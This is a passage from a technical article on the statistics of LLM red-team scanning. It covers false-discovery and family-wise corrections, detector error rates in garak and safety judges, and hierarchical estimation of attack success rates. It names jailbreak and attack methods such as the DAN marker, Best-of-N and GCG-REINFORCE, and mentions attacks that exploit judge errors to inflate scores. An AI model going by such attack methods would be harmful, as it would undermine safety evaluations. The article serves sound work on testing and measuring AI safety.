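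The thresholds come from a rough estimate of how many flagged pairs are false. If the tester flags everything with a p-value up to some cut-off, the expected number of false findings is at most *m* times the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.021, that is 10 × 0.021 = 0.21 false findings in a list of five, or about 4%. At 0.034, it is 0.34 in a list of six, or nearly 6%, which exceeds *q*. The procedure picks the highest cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false findings at or below *q*. At a *q* of 0.10, it would flag the same seven pairs as uncorrected testing, but the tester could state a limit on the FDR.

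That limit applies to an average over many scans. Benjamini and Hochberg explain that nobody can guarantee the false share of a single list, because if no pair has a real problem, every finding on the list is false. In that case, the procedure limits the chance of reporting any findings to at most 5%. Once some pairs have real problems, the chance of at least one false finding can rise well above 5%.

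The original proof requires independent p-values for the pairs that are within tolerance. In a scan, several detectors may score the same responses, so the p-values often won't be independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high test result on any pair within tolerance must never make high results on the other pairs less likely. Two keyword detectors with overlapping word lists would plausibly meet this condition, but two detectors that can never mark the same response as a hit might not. The result also covers count-based tests and null hypotheses that span a range of values, both of which a scan needs.

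For every other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests, which lowers *q* from 0.05 to 0.017 and leaves two findings in the example. For 200 tests it is 5.88, and the top pair needs 25 hits in 500 instead of the 23 that Bonferroni requires. The thresholds are more lenient than Bonferroni's only from the sixth pair down, so a tester who expects a short list gains nothing from this version. It protects against arrangements that seldom occur. A closely related worst case, in which the chance of any error is multiplied by this same sum, requires a joint distribution that Benjamini and Yekutieli call "quite bizarre".

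Madras and colleagues have already used FDR control in AI safety research, as the basis of a method for finding behaviour patterns in models.

### Learning the dependence from the data

Bonferroni and Holm protect against the worst possible dependence between tests, so they lose power when the tests are positively correlated. *The Romano–Wolf multiple-hypothesis correction in Stata* (Clarke, Romano and Wolf, 2020) illustrates the loss with 100 tests whose results follow normal distributions, with the same correlation between every two tests. The p-value cut-off that keeps the FWER at 5% is Bonferroni's 0.0005 at zero correlation, 0.0012 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.0089 at 0.9. With perfect correlation, the 100 tests amount to one, so the cut-off is 0.05.

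Resampling methods estimate this dependence from the data. In a scan, the Romano-Wolf procedure could run as follows:

1. For each pair, calculate how far the ASR is above the tolerance, measured in standard errors.
2. Create an artificial scan by drawing prompts at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. Each prompt brings along all of its responses and all of their detector scores.
3. For each pair, calculate how far the ASR in the artificial scan is above the ASR in the real one, again in standard errors, and write down the largest value across all pairs.
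4. Repeat this many times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these largest deviations exceed.
5. Flag every pair above the threshold, remove those pairs, find a new threshold from the rest, and continue until no more pairs qualify.

If several detectors tend to flag the same responses, their random errors occur together, so the largest deviation in an artificial scan is usually smaller than it would be with independent errors. This lowers the threshold without anyone having to specify how the pairs are related.

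Westfall and Young introduced an earlier resampling method in 1993. It relies on subset pivotality, which means that the joint behaviour of any group of tests must not depend on whether the hypotheses outside the group are true. Tests of the entries in a correlation matrix, for example, break this condition because how two sample correlations vary together depends on the true value of a third. When the condition fails, the method may limit the FWER only if every null hypothesis is true. Romano and Wolf removed the need for this condition in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*.

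Neither method gives the unconditional guarantee that Holm's does. As Clarke and colleagues note, the Romano-Wolf procedure controls the FWER only approximately, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows while the number of tests stays fixed. A scan of a well-behaved model is a hard case because many pairs have hardly any hits. If a pair has two hits, on two different prompts, about one artificial scan in seven will contain neither, and a pair with no hits has no variation to resample. The power a scan could gain also depends on how closely its pairs are related, so the gain may be small for pairs from unrelated probes.

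### Simulations with AI evaluations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tests these corrections on simulated data that resemble AI evaluations. The paper introduces evalstats, a free Python package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations, and the simulations were meant to find sensible defaults. Each simulated evaluation scored 3, 5, 10 or 20 systems on the same 15 to 1,000 items and compared every pair of systems. The scores were pass or fail, continuous, or on a five-point scale. Each setting was simulated 500 times.

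The simulations measured two things. One was the FWER when no system was better than any other. The other was power, in the demanding sense of how often the truly best system came out significantly different from all the rest. For pass-or-fail scores, the averages at the 0.05 level were:

| Correction | FWER | Best system singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
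| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between hypotheses. If system A differs from system B, a third system can't be equal to both. So once a test finds that A and B differ, at most one of the two remaining comparisons can have a true null hypothesis, and the next threshold can be 0.05 instead of 0.025.

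The methods that control the FWER differ in power by less than two percentage points. Benjamini-Hochberg has more power, as expected from its less strict criterion, but the paper lists it only for reference because it doesn't control the FWER when some systems really differ.

For 30 items or more, the paper recommends Romano-Wolf, which kept FWER close to the intended 5% and had slightly more power than most of the other methods. Below 30 items, where Romano-Wolf became unstable, it recommends Shaffer. With ten items from real benchmarks, Romano-Wolf's FWER reached 7.8%. Westfall-Young's FWER reached 6.9% at 50 items on pass-or-fail data, and the method took nearly 40 times as long to run. If any system has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, the paper recommends Shaffer for all comparisons, whatever the sample size.

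These simulations compare systems with each other, and they don't model 200 scanner pairs that each face a fixed tolerance. Shaffer's shortcut needs comparisons that logically constrain one another, but the ASR for leaked product keys doesn't constrain the ASR for malware. Without such links, Shaffer's procedure is identical to Holm's. The exception for rare outcomes would also apply to most scans of a safe model, since some pairs are bound to have fewer than five hits. Holm is therefore a reasonable default for a tester who wants to control the FWER across scanner pairs, though these simulations weren't designed to answer that question.

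### Lost power and the choice between FWER and FDR

The usual objection to correction is that it hides real problems. In the earlier hypothetical scan, 20 of 200 pairs had a true ASR of 3.3%, and Bonferroni flagged one or two of them. Holm would do no better in practice, because its threshold falls from 23 hits to 22 only after 118 other pairs have been flagged.

Benjamini-Hochberg would barely help either, since it would report only about two findings per scan. To flag pairs with 20 hits, it needs at least 13 pairs with that many, and this scan produces about five. The real problems are so close to the 2% tolerance that few of them stand out, and the procedure's threshold loosens only when many pairs do.

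If the 20 pairs instead have a true ASR of 5%, Bonferroni finds about 14 of them. Benjamini-Hochberg finds about 17, because there are now enough strong results to lower its threshold to 20 hits, but it also adds roughly one false finding every two scans. Benjamini and Hochberg saw the same pattern in their own simulations. With 32 tests that all had real effects of various sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of them and Benjamini-Hochberg detected 65%. With four tests, two of which had real effects, the figures were 62% and 70%.

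More data can help more than a gentler correction. With 2,500 independent responses per pair instead of 500, Bonferroni would catch about three quarters of the pairs at 3.3%. The evalstats paper gives a real example with 28 comparisons among eight prompts for a small model. The corrected analysis could rule out the worst prompt only 3% of the time with 20 test items, but 97% of the time with 80. Collecting five times as many responses takes five times as many calls to the model, and more answers to the same prompts help less than new prompts. Still, if no findings remain after correction, the scan may have been too small to detect the differences that matter.

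How strictly to control error depends on how the findings will be used. Benjamini and Hochberg say that controlling the FWER matters when a single error is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. Their example is a trial that compares several new treatments with a standard one and then picks a winner from those that look better. The same reasoning applies to a rule that blocks a model's release if any of a few named pairs exceeds its tolerance, because one false finding would stop the release.

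Naming a few pairs in advance also makes a strict correction less likely to miss a real vulnerability. With five pairs, Bonferroni sets the significance level for each at 0.01, so a pair needs at least 19 hits in 500 attempts to be flagged. A pair with a true ASR of 3.3% is flagged about 30% of the time, compared with 7% when it is one of 200 pairs.

Controlling the FDR suits screening, where findings go on to a second round of checks. Benjamini and Hochberg mention the search for new drugs among many chemicals, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would overload the confirmatory stage. A security team that will read the responses behind every flagged pair is in a similar position, and it could reasonably accept an FDR of 10% or 20% if the reading takes little time.

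One of their medical examples shows that the choice of correction can determine whether a study's main finding remains significant. A trial with 421 heart attack patients compared two clot-dissolving treatments on 15 outcomes. Its researchers made no correction and reported substantially lower mortality with one treatment, based on a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni sets the threshold at 0.0033, which leaves three findings, about allergic reactions and bleeding, and removes the one about mortality. The FDR procedure keeps four, including mortality. A tester who saw both results before choosing would be tempted to pick the convenient one, so the error rate and its level have to be fixed before the scan.

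An FDR guarantee covers the list as a whole. If a press release reports only one pair from the bottom of a 20-pair list, the chance that that finding is false may be far above 5%. A claim about a single pair needs a stricter test or a confirmation run.

### Detector errors that pass every threshold

Every procedure above treats a hit as a real failure. Suppose a pair has no real failures, but its detector has a false positive rate of 5%. It will produce about 25 hits in 500 responses. Tested against a tolerance of 2%, 25 hits give a p-value of about 0.00004, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025 for 200 tests. Because 23 hits are enough for significance at that threshold, the pair would appear on the corrected list in about 69% of scans.

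A stricter threshold can even raise the proportion of false findings in the list. Without correction, this harmless pair has a 98% chance of being flagged, compared with 58% for a pair with a perfect detector and a true ASR of 3.3%. Bonferroni lowers those chances to 69% and 7%, so the harmless pair goes from less than twice as likely to be flagged to almost ten times as likely. This happens because correction removes findings with weak statistical evidence, and a bad detector can produce very strong evidence for a false finding.

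Benjamini-Hochberg has a further weakness, because every strong result makes it easier to flag the others. If 20 harmless pairs have such detectors, their hit counts look like those of 20 pairs with a true ASR of 5%. The threshold again drops to 20 hits, and the scan flags about 18 pairs. If the other 180 pairs are within tolerance, all 18 findings are false, although the tester set the FDR at 5%. Resampling can't reveal the problem either, because every artificial scan reuses the same detector verdicts.

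## The view that detector errors must be fixed first

Every correction in the previous section takes the detector's verdicts as its input. The resulting p-values concern how often the detector marks a response as a hit, but a security team wants to know how often the model fails. People who want detector errors fixed first argue that these two rates can differ widely, so even a careful correction for 200 tests may leave the team not knowing how often the model fails. They worry about cases like the harmless pair that passed Bonferroni because its detector had a 5% false positive rate.

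The same thing can happen with published results. Guan and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, read the scores off a chart and found that an automatic judge had credited o1 with 274 safe responses and Claude with 247. That difference has a p-value of about 0.004, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for a dozen comparisons. But Guan and colleagues also had people check the responses, and the human labels put the safe shares at 92% and 90%, with a p-value of 0.38. The judge had understated Claude's score by 11 points and o1's by only 4.5. (Guan and colleagues had larger internal tests as well, and Beyer and colleagues consider their overall findings sound.)

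### Working back from hits to real failures

The earlier formula for the expected ASR, with *r* as the pair's true failure rate, rearranges to

expected ASR = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × *r*.

Each extra point of real failure adds less than a point to the expected ASR. Solving for *r* and putting in the observed ASR gives an estimate of the true rate:

*r* = (observed ASR − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate).

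Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the estimator fails when the test's sensitivity equals its false positive rate. A positive result is then equally likely with or without the disease, and the estimator's denominator is zero.

Suppose a pair has 30 hits in 500 responses, an ASR of 6%, and its detector has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The ASR corrected for detector errors is (0.06 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05), or about 1.2%, which is within the 2% tolerance. About 25 of the 30 hits are probably false. A test that used the raw hit count would have flagged this pair even with Bonferroni's threshold of 23 hits.

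The correction is only as good as the two detector rates that go into it. With the same 6% ASR and a sensitivity of 0.9, small changes in the false positive rate make a big difference:

| False positive rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.4% |
| 4% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 6% | 0% |
| 7% | −1.2% |

A one-point difference separates a pair within tolerance from one above it. Sensitivity matters much less when failures are rare. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the estimate only from 1.2% to 1.5%.

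The Rogan-Gladen estimator often produces a negative failure rate, which is impossible, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 antibody surveys. Their main complaint is that people treat the test's error rates as known exactly, when those rates always come from data. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen did allow for estimated rates, but the confidence interval they proposed performs poorly.

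Ignoring this uncertainty makes the result look more precise than it is. Suppose the tester estimated the detector's rates from 200 harmless responses and 50 real failures, all labelled by hand. If those rates were exact, the standard error of the 1.2% estimate would be about 1.2 percentage points. Including their uncertainty raises it to about 2.2 points. The 95% interval then runs from zero to about 5.5%, so the tester can't tell whether the pair is above or below the tolerance.

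Increasing the scan from 500 to 5,000 responses lowers the standard error only to 1.8 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled harmless responses. Estimating a false positive rate of 5% to within half a point takes about 7,300 labelled harmless responses.

### How often garak's default detectors are wrong

The most direct evidence on scanners comes from Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*. They ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 against Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times with up to 100 prompts per category and collected about 23,000 responses. Because the temperature was 0, the three runs mostly repeat each other, so far fewer than 23,000 responses are independent.

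Garak's default detector and an LLM judge, Grok-4.1 with general instructions, each gave a verdict on every response. The default detectors are mostly fixed rules, such as keyword matches. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six categories. They differed on 97% of responses in the Misleading category and 1.3% in the Continuation category.

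When two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which. For the 22 categories, Erez and colleagues therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, check each response without seeing the earlier verdicts. Measured against this verifier, the default detectors were right 72% of the time on average and the LLM judge 89%. The averages hide large differences:

| Category | Default detector | LLM judge |
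|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |

The default detector did better in only four categories: Leak Replay, TAP, AV Spam Scanning and, narrowly, ANSI Escape. Its perfect score on AV Spam Scanning makes sense because those probes try to make the model print standard test strings for virus and spam filters, which a simple rule can match exactly.

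The 2% accuracy for Misleading is too low to be random error. Reversing every verdict would make that detector 98% accurate, so it and the verifier probably use different definitions of failure. For Topic, neither the default detector nor the judge matched the verifier well. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both have low accuracy, the success criterion may be ambiguous, and the attack may then need to be refined or dropped.

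These accuracy figures cover only categories chosen because the two detectors disagreed, which guarantees many errors, so 72% is not garak's overall accuracy. The verifier is also an LLM, and if it makes the same mistakes as the LLM judge, 89% is too high. The only human check was by the paper's first author, who labelled 200 responses and agreed with the verifier on 93%. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, the verifier labelled the response a successful attack and the human didn't. Three of those ten were in ANSI Escape, although the sample averaged only about eight responses per category, so the near-tie in that category means very little.

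Accuracy is also not enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which needs sensitivity and the false positive rate separately. A detector that is right 72% of the time could be missing real failures, flagging false ones, or both. Erez and colleagues instead put a band around each ASR, extending it in each direction by the judge's rate of disagreement with the verifier, and report that it can reach 33 percentage points either way. This band is a worst case because it allows for every error to go in the same direction.

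Better detectors needn't cost much. Using the LLM judge everywhere added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost between $14 and $15. Replacing only the few worst default detectors raised average accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for 15 cents. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements, then fell to 89.3% with all 22, because some of the rule-based defaults were more accurate than the judge.

### What garak publishes about its detectors

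garak's developers have tested some of the detectors on labelled responses and provide the results in a file. According to garak's documentation, the labels come partly from people and partly from LLMs. The file gives each tested detector's recall for hits, which is its sensitivity, and its recall for passes. One minus the recall for passes is the false positive rate, so a user can look up both numbers that the Rogan-Gladen estimator needs.

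But garak ranks detectors by a different number, the F1 score, and labels a score above 0.8 "Excellent". F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of hits that are real failures. Precision depends on how common failures are in the test data, so the label is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a scan of a safe model. The detector from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and harmless responses, its precision is 95% and its F1 is 0.92. On a pair with a true failure rate of 1.2%, the same detector has a precision of 18% and an F1 of 0.30, which garak would label "Poor".

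The documentation also warns that F1 may not mean much for detectors that search for a fixed marker. One jailbreak detector looks for the text "[DAN]", which the attack asks the model to put at the start of its answer. If the model complies but leaves out the marker, the detector misses the failure.

When garak has no metrics for a detector, it treats the detector as perfect, so an untested detector can get a narrower confidence interval than a tested one. Testing a detector can therefore make its results look less certain, and a reader who takes narrow intervals as a sign of quality would put more trust in results from untested detectors.

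### Error rates that change with the model and the attack

A detector's error rates change, so measuring them once isn't enough. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 human-labelled responses, half harmful and half harmless. The judges' false positive rates ranged from 10% to 22%, and one judge, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful responses.

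The researchers then had an LLM rewrite the responses in other styles without changing their content. A human annotator gave the rewritten responses almost the same labels as before, but the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful responses when they read like stories, up from 12%. A model that tends to answer harmful requests with stories would therefore be rated safer by this judge than one that answers in bullet points. The baseline rates are also uncertain, because each false positive rate comes from only 50 harmless responses. Six errors in 50 gives a rate of 12%, but the true rate could be between about 5% and 24%.

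Beyer and colleagues looked for the same problem on a much larger scale. They ran ten attacks against 25 models and had two popular judges, from StrongREJECT and HarmBench, score all 5.27 million responses. StrongREJECT's judge uses a stricter definition of success and, as expected, gave lower ASRs. Comparisons between models could still be valid if the gap were constant, but it varied by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models, including among four models derived from Mistral 7B. This part of the study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was wrong in any given case.

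Sometimes a quirk of one model causes detector errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. They recommend that researchers report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges on responses to actual attacks. It used 2,746 of its human-labelled responses, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and on 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing the cut-off for a hit didn't help. For Llama's responses to one attack, the judge JailJudge had only a 48% chance of scoring a randomly chosen harmful response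 higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

In that study, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the test left out nearly all the plain refusals that any judge would get right. It therefore measured how judges do on the hard cases, which are the responses most likely to become false hits in a scan. The results don't mean that a detector will be wrong half the time in an ordinary scan.

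Some attacks can also raise their scores by exploiting these mistakes. Best-of-N does so by making many attempts. Another attack, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts, which may reward prompts that fool the judge. When the researchers followed several attacks step by step, human raters did not consistently find responses from later steps more harmful. The researchers then multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision to remove the false hits. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction is only partial because it leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed.

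There is only weak evidence that adding more judges fixes detector errors. Judges that make the same mistakes will outvote one that is right. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. Erez and colleagues tried a majority vote of three LLM judges, which scored 88.1%, slightly below the best single judge.

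### High agreement with people is not enough

Researchers often check a judge against a small set of human labels, report high agreement, and then run their tests on the judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* shows that this doesn't prevent false positives. Its simulations used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on pass-or-fail scores. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At a kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would call "almost perfect", a biased judge could produce false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

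For scores on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that high agreement mostly reflects small random errors. If a judge has little random error but slightly favours one group, a significance test will detect that bias.

The paper also gives an example with real student essays. Six LLM judges from different providers scored 860 essays on four topics, and their average scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters. Tests on the judges' scores found that essay quality differed by topic (p = 0.0002), and three of the six comparisons between topics remained significant after Holm's correction. But trained human raters' scores for the same 860 essays showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The judges had been slightly generous on one topic and slightly harsh on another. Holm's correction worked as intended, but it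 could not detect this bias in the scores.

### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and the false positive rate. The detector scores every response, people label a random sample of them, and the tester computes

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + *w* × (detector's ASR on all responses − detector's ASR in the sample).

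The weight *w* sets how much the estimate relies on the detector. Suppose a detector flags 6% of 5,000 responses. People read a random 200, including 14 (7%) that the detector flagged. They find four real failures (2%), all among those 14. Because the sample has a higher share of flagged responses than the full set, it probably has a higher share of failures too, so the estimate should be a little below 2%. With *w* at 1, the estimate is 2% + (6% − 7%), or 1%.

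In this example, a weight of 1 gives the detector so much influence that its many false hits would make the estimate less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, sets the weight from the data. Here the weight would be about 0.28, giving an estimate of 1.7%.

The benefit depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the detector's verdicts and the human labels. If people label *n* of *N* responses, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from

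*n* ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n* ÷ *N*))

human labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.27, so 200 labels do the work of about 270. The evalstats paper suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using.

PPI requires a random sample of all the responses. Many testers read only the hits, so they learn how many of those are false but nothing about the failures the detector missed. Testers also shouldn't adjust a judge using the same labels they later use to correct it, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is.

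The number of labels needed is a bigger obstacle in a scan. The evalstats paper recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, which comes to 6,000 for 200 pairs. Even 30 per pair is too few when failures are rare. If a pair's true failure rate is 2%, a random sample of 30 responses has a 55% chance of containing no failures.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, take a different approach, with a test that estimates the detector's error rates explicitly. Their null hypothesis is that the model fails at least as often as the tolerance, so the test has to find evidence that the model is safe. It works as follows:

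1. People label a small set of responses, and the tester uses it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate.
2. The tester converts the tolerance into the ASR that the judge would report for a model exactly at the tolerance.
3. The tester subtracts a safety margin, which covers chance variation in the scan and the uncertainty in both detector rates.
4. The model passes if the judge's ASR is below the result.

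For a 2% tolerance, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the converted tolerance is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 6.7%. With 500 responses in the scan and the same labelled data as before (200 harmless responses and 50 failures), the margin at the 0.05 level is 3.1 points. Subtracting the margin means a pair with 18 hits or fewer counts as safe. A tester who wants to flag bad pairs can add the margin instead and flag those with 49 hits or more. Results from 19 to 48 hits are inconclusive.

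A pair that never fails will produce about 25 false hits and pass the safety test less than 10% of the time. A pair needs a true failure rate of about 5.6% to have an even chance of reaching 49 hits.

Feng and colleagues also worked out when using a judge is better than testing only the human labels. By their formula, with a tolerance of 2%, a true failure rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.9, the judge helps only if its false positive rate is below about 0.45%. All four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested had false positive rates far above that.

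In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, PPI usually had more power than the new test. Both had less power than a version of the test that used the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of power because explicit error rates help a tester choose a better judge. They also warn that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare, as they are in most scans of a safe model.

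### Chance error after the repair

People who favour correction across the whole scan reply that the multiple comparisons problem would remain even with perfect detectors. The ten false findings expected in the hypothetical scan of 200 harmless pairs would come from chance alone.

A tester can make both corrections. The evalstats package first adjusts its estimates for judge errors and then controls the FWER. In 717,600 simulated analyses, with and without a judge, this kept false positives close to the intended rate. When three systems were compared, using the judge still gave an average of nine points more power than using the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues also call for a correction such as Bonferroni if a tester uses the same labels to pick a judge and then calibrate it.

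In a large scan, though, making both corrections makes real failures harder to detect. In the example with a 5% false positive rate, applying Bonferroni to 200 pairs raises the flagging threshold from 49 hits to 67. A pair would then need a true failure rate of nearly 10%, five times the tolerance, to have an even chance of being flagged. Pairs that use the same detector also share any mistake in its estimated false positive rate. If the estimate is too low, many harmless pairs could cross the threshold together.

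The best argument for fixing detectors first is the size of their errors. With 500 independent responses and a true failure rate of 2%, sampling gives the ASR a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. A detector with a 3% false positive rate adds nearly three points to the ASR in every scan. Better detectors also reduce missed failures, which no correction for multiple tests can do.

Waiting for perfect detectors isn't realistic either. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that language is too ambiguous for any set of rules to cover every case, and that image generation advanced quickly despite flawed metrics. They suggest a modest check for any new attack, defence or model, in which people read about 100 responses to see whether the judge still works. That sample can expose a detector like the one for MalwareGen, which agreed with the verifier only 21% of the time. But it is too small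 to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 3%, a difference that can decide the verdict for a pair with a 2% tolerance.

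## The view that all pairs should be estimated together

Corrections for multiple tests sort pairs into flagged and unflagged. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, think the question should instead be how large each effect is. In social policy, where most of their examples come from, hardly any effect is exactly zero, so they see little point in guarding against rejecting a null hypothesis that nobody believes. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong ("Type S" errors, for sign) or its size badly wrong ("Type M" errors, for magnitude).

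The same complaint applies to a scan with a 2% tolerance. A security team has little reason to treat a true ASR of 1.9% differently from one of 2.1%, but it does want to know whether a rate is closer to 2% or to 20%.

The Bonferroni correction leaves each estimate unchanged but requires stronger evidence, which is equivalent to widening the interval. Gelman and colleagues instead use a hierarchical model that estimates all the effects together and pulls each estimate toward the others, most strongly where there is little data. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling.

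They tested the hierarchical model on simulated data based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects differed only slightly between schools, and each estimate was noisy. When they analysed the schools separately without correction, 7% of the 28 comparisons between schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right direction. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the simulations. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% of comparisons were significant, 89% of those had the right direction, and only 5% of simulations had any. When the true differences were twice as large, the model still found fewer significant comparisons than the separate analyses (3% against 12%), so, like ordinary corrections, it is more reliable but detects fewer real differences.

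### Why the highest rate is usually too high

Suppose all 200 pairs in a scan have a true ASR of 2% and 500 responses each. Each pair's measured ASR is correct on average, but the highest of the 200 will average about 3.9%. The highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the truth because chance probably raised it, an effect called the winner's curse.

A significance threshold has the same effect. If a pair has a true ASR of 3.3% and the tester flags pairs with 16 or more hits, its measured ASR averages 3.8% in the scans that flag it. With Bonferroni's threshold of 23 hits, the average is 4.9%, because the pair needs an unusually high count to be flagged. The stricter correction produces fewer false findings but exaggerates the real ones more. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that the relative exaggeration grows as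 power falls for normally distributed estimates, and names corrections for multiple comparisons as one cause of low power.

The winner's curse also affects AI leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and estimated that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the top score's 13 increases during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. They also split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, using one half to rank the models and the other to score them again. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before their correction and by 0.73 points after it.

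Their correction repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks, ranks the models again, and measures how far each new winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of true scores, but it requires every model to attempt the same tasks, and the pairs in a scan mostly use different prompts. A hierarchical model can be fitted to pairs that use different prompts.

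### Building the model

The first step is to assume, as in the exact binomial test, that the number of hits in a pair follows a binomial distribution with the pair's true rate.

The second step says that the true rates themselves come from a common distribution. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Beta(1,49) has a mean of 2%. It puts about 63% of pairs below 2% and about one pair in 175 above 10%. After *h* hits in *n* responses, the estimate is

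estimated rate = (*a* + *h*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Beta(1,49) therefore works like 50 extra responses that contained one hit. A pair with 2 hits in 10 has a raw rate of 20% and an estimate of 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. A pair with 8 hits in 100 has a raw rate of 8% and an estimate of 9 ÷ 150, or 6%. The second pair now ranks higher because ten responses are weak evidence for a rate as unusual as 20%. The first pair's 95% interval runs from about 1% to 12%, compared with 3% to 56% from the ten responses alone.

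With plenty of data, the pull is slight. A pair with 23 hits in 500 goes from 4.6% to 4.4%.

In practice, the third step is to estimate *a* and *b* from the scan rather than choose Beta(1,49) in advance. The tester does this by comparing how much the ASRs vary across pairs with how much they would vary by chance. With 500 responses per pair and rates near 2%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. If the measured ASRs vary no more than that, the model treats the pairs as nearly identical and pulls their estimates close together. If the standard deviation is 2 points, most of the variation is real and the model pulls the estimates together much less. A fully Bayesian version starts with broad distributions for *a* and *b* and includes the uncertainty about them in every estimate.

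The model can also use what the tester knows about each pair. It then usually works with log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so that effects can add up without pushing a rate below 0 or above 1:

log-odds of a pair's rate = overall level + category effect + detector effect + pair effect.

Each type of effect has its own distribution, with a spread that the model estimates. The estimate for a pair with few responses now moves toward what is typical of its attack category and detector. Suppose malware pairs follow Beta(5,45), with a mean of 10%, and product-key pairs follow Beta(0.25,49.75), with a mean of 0.5%. After two hits in 10 responses, the estimate is about 12% for a malware pair and about 4% for a product-key pair.

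The detector effect is harder to interpret because, in a default garak scan, a detector may score just one kind of attack. If its pairs all have high rates, the attack may work well or the detector may flag too much, and the statistical model can't separate these explanations.

### Uses in AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this approach. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it as especially useful for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They state that it needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because a single model estimates every quantity at once.

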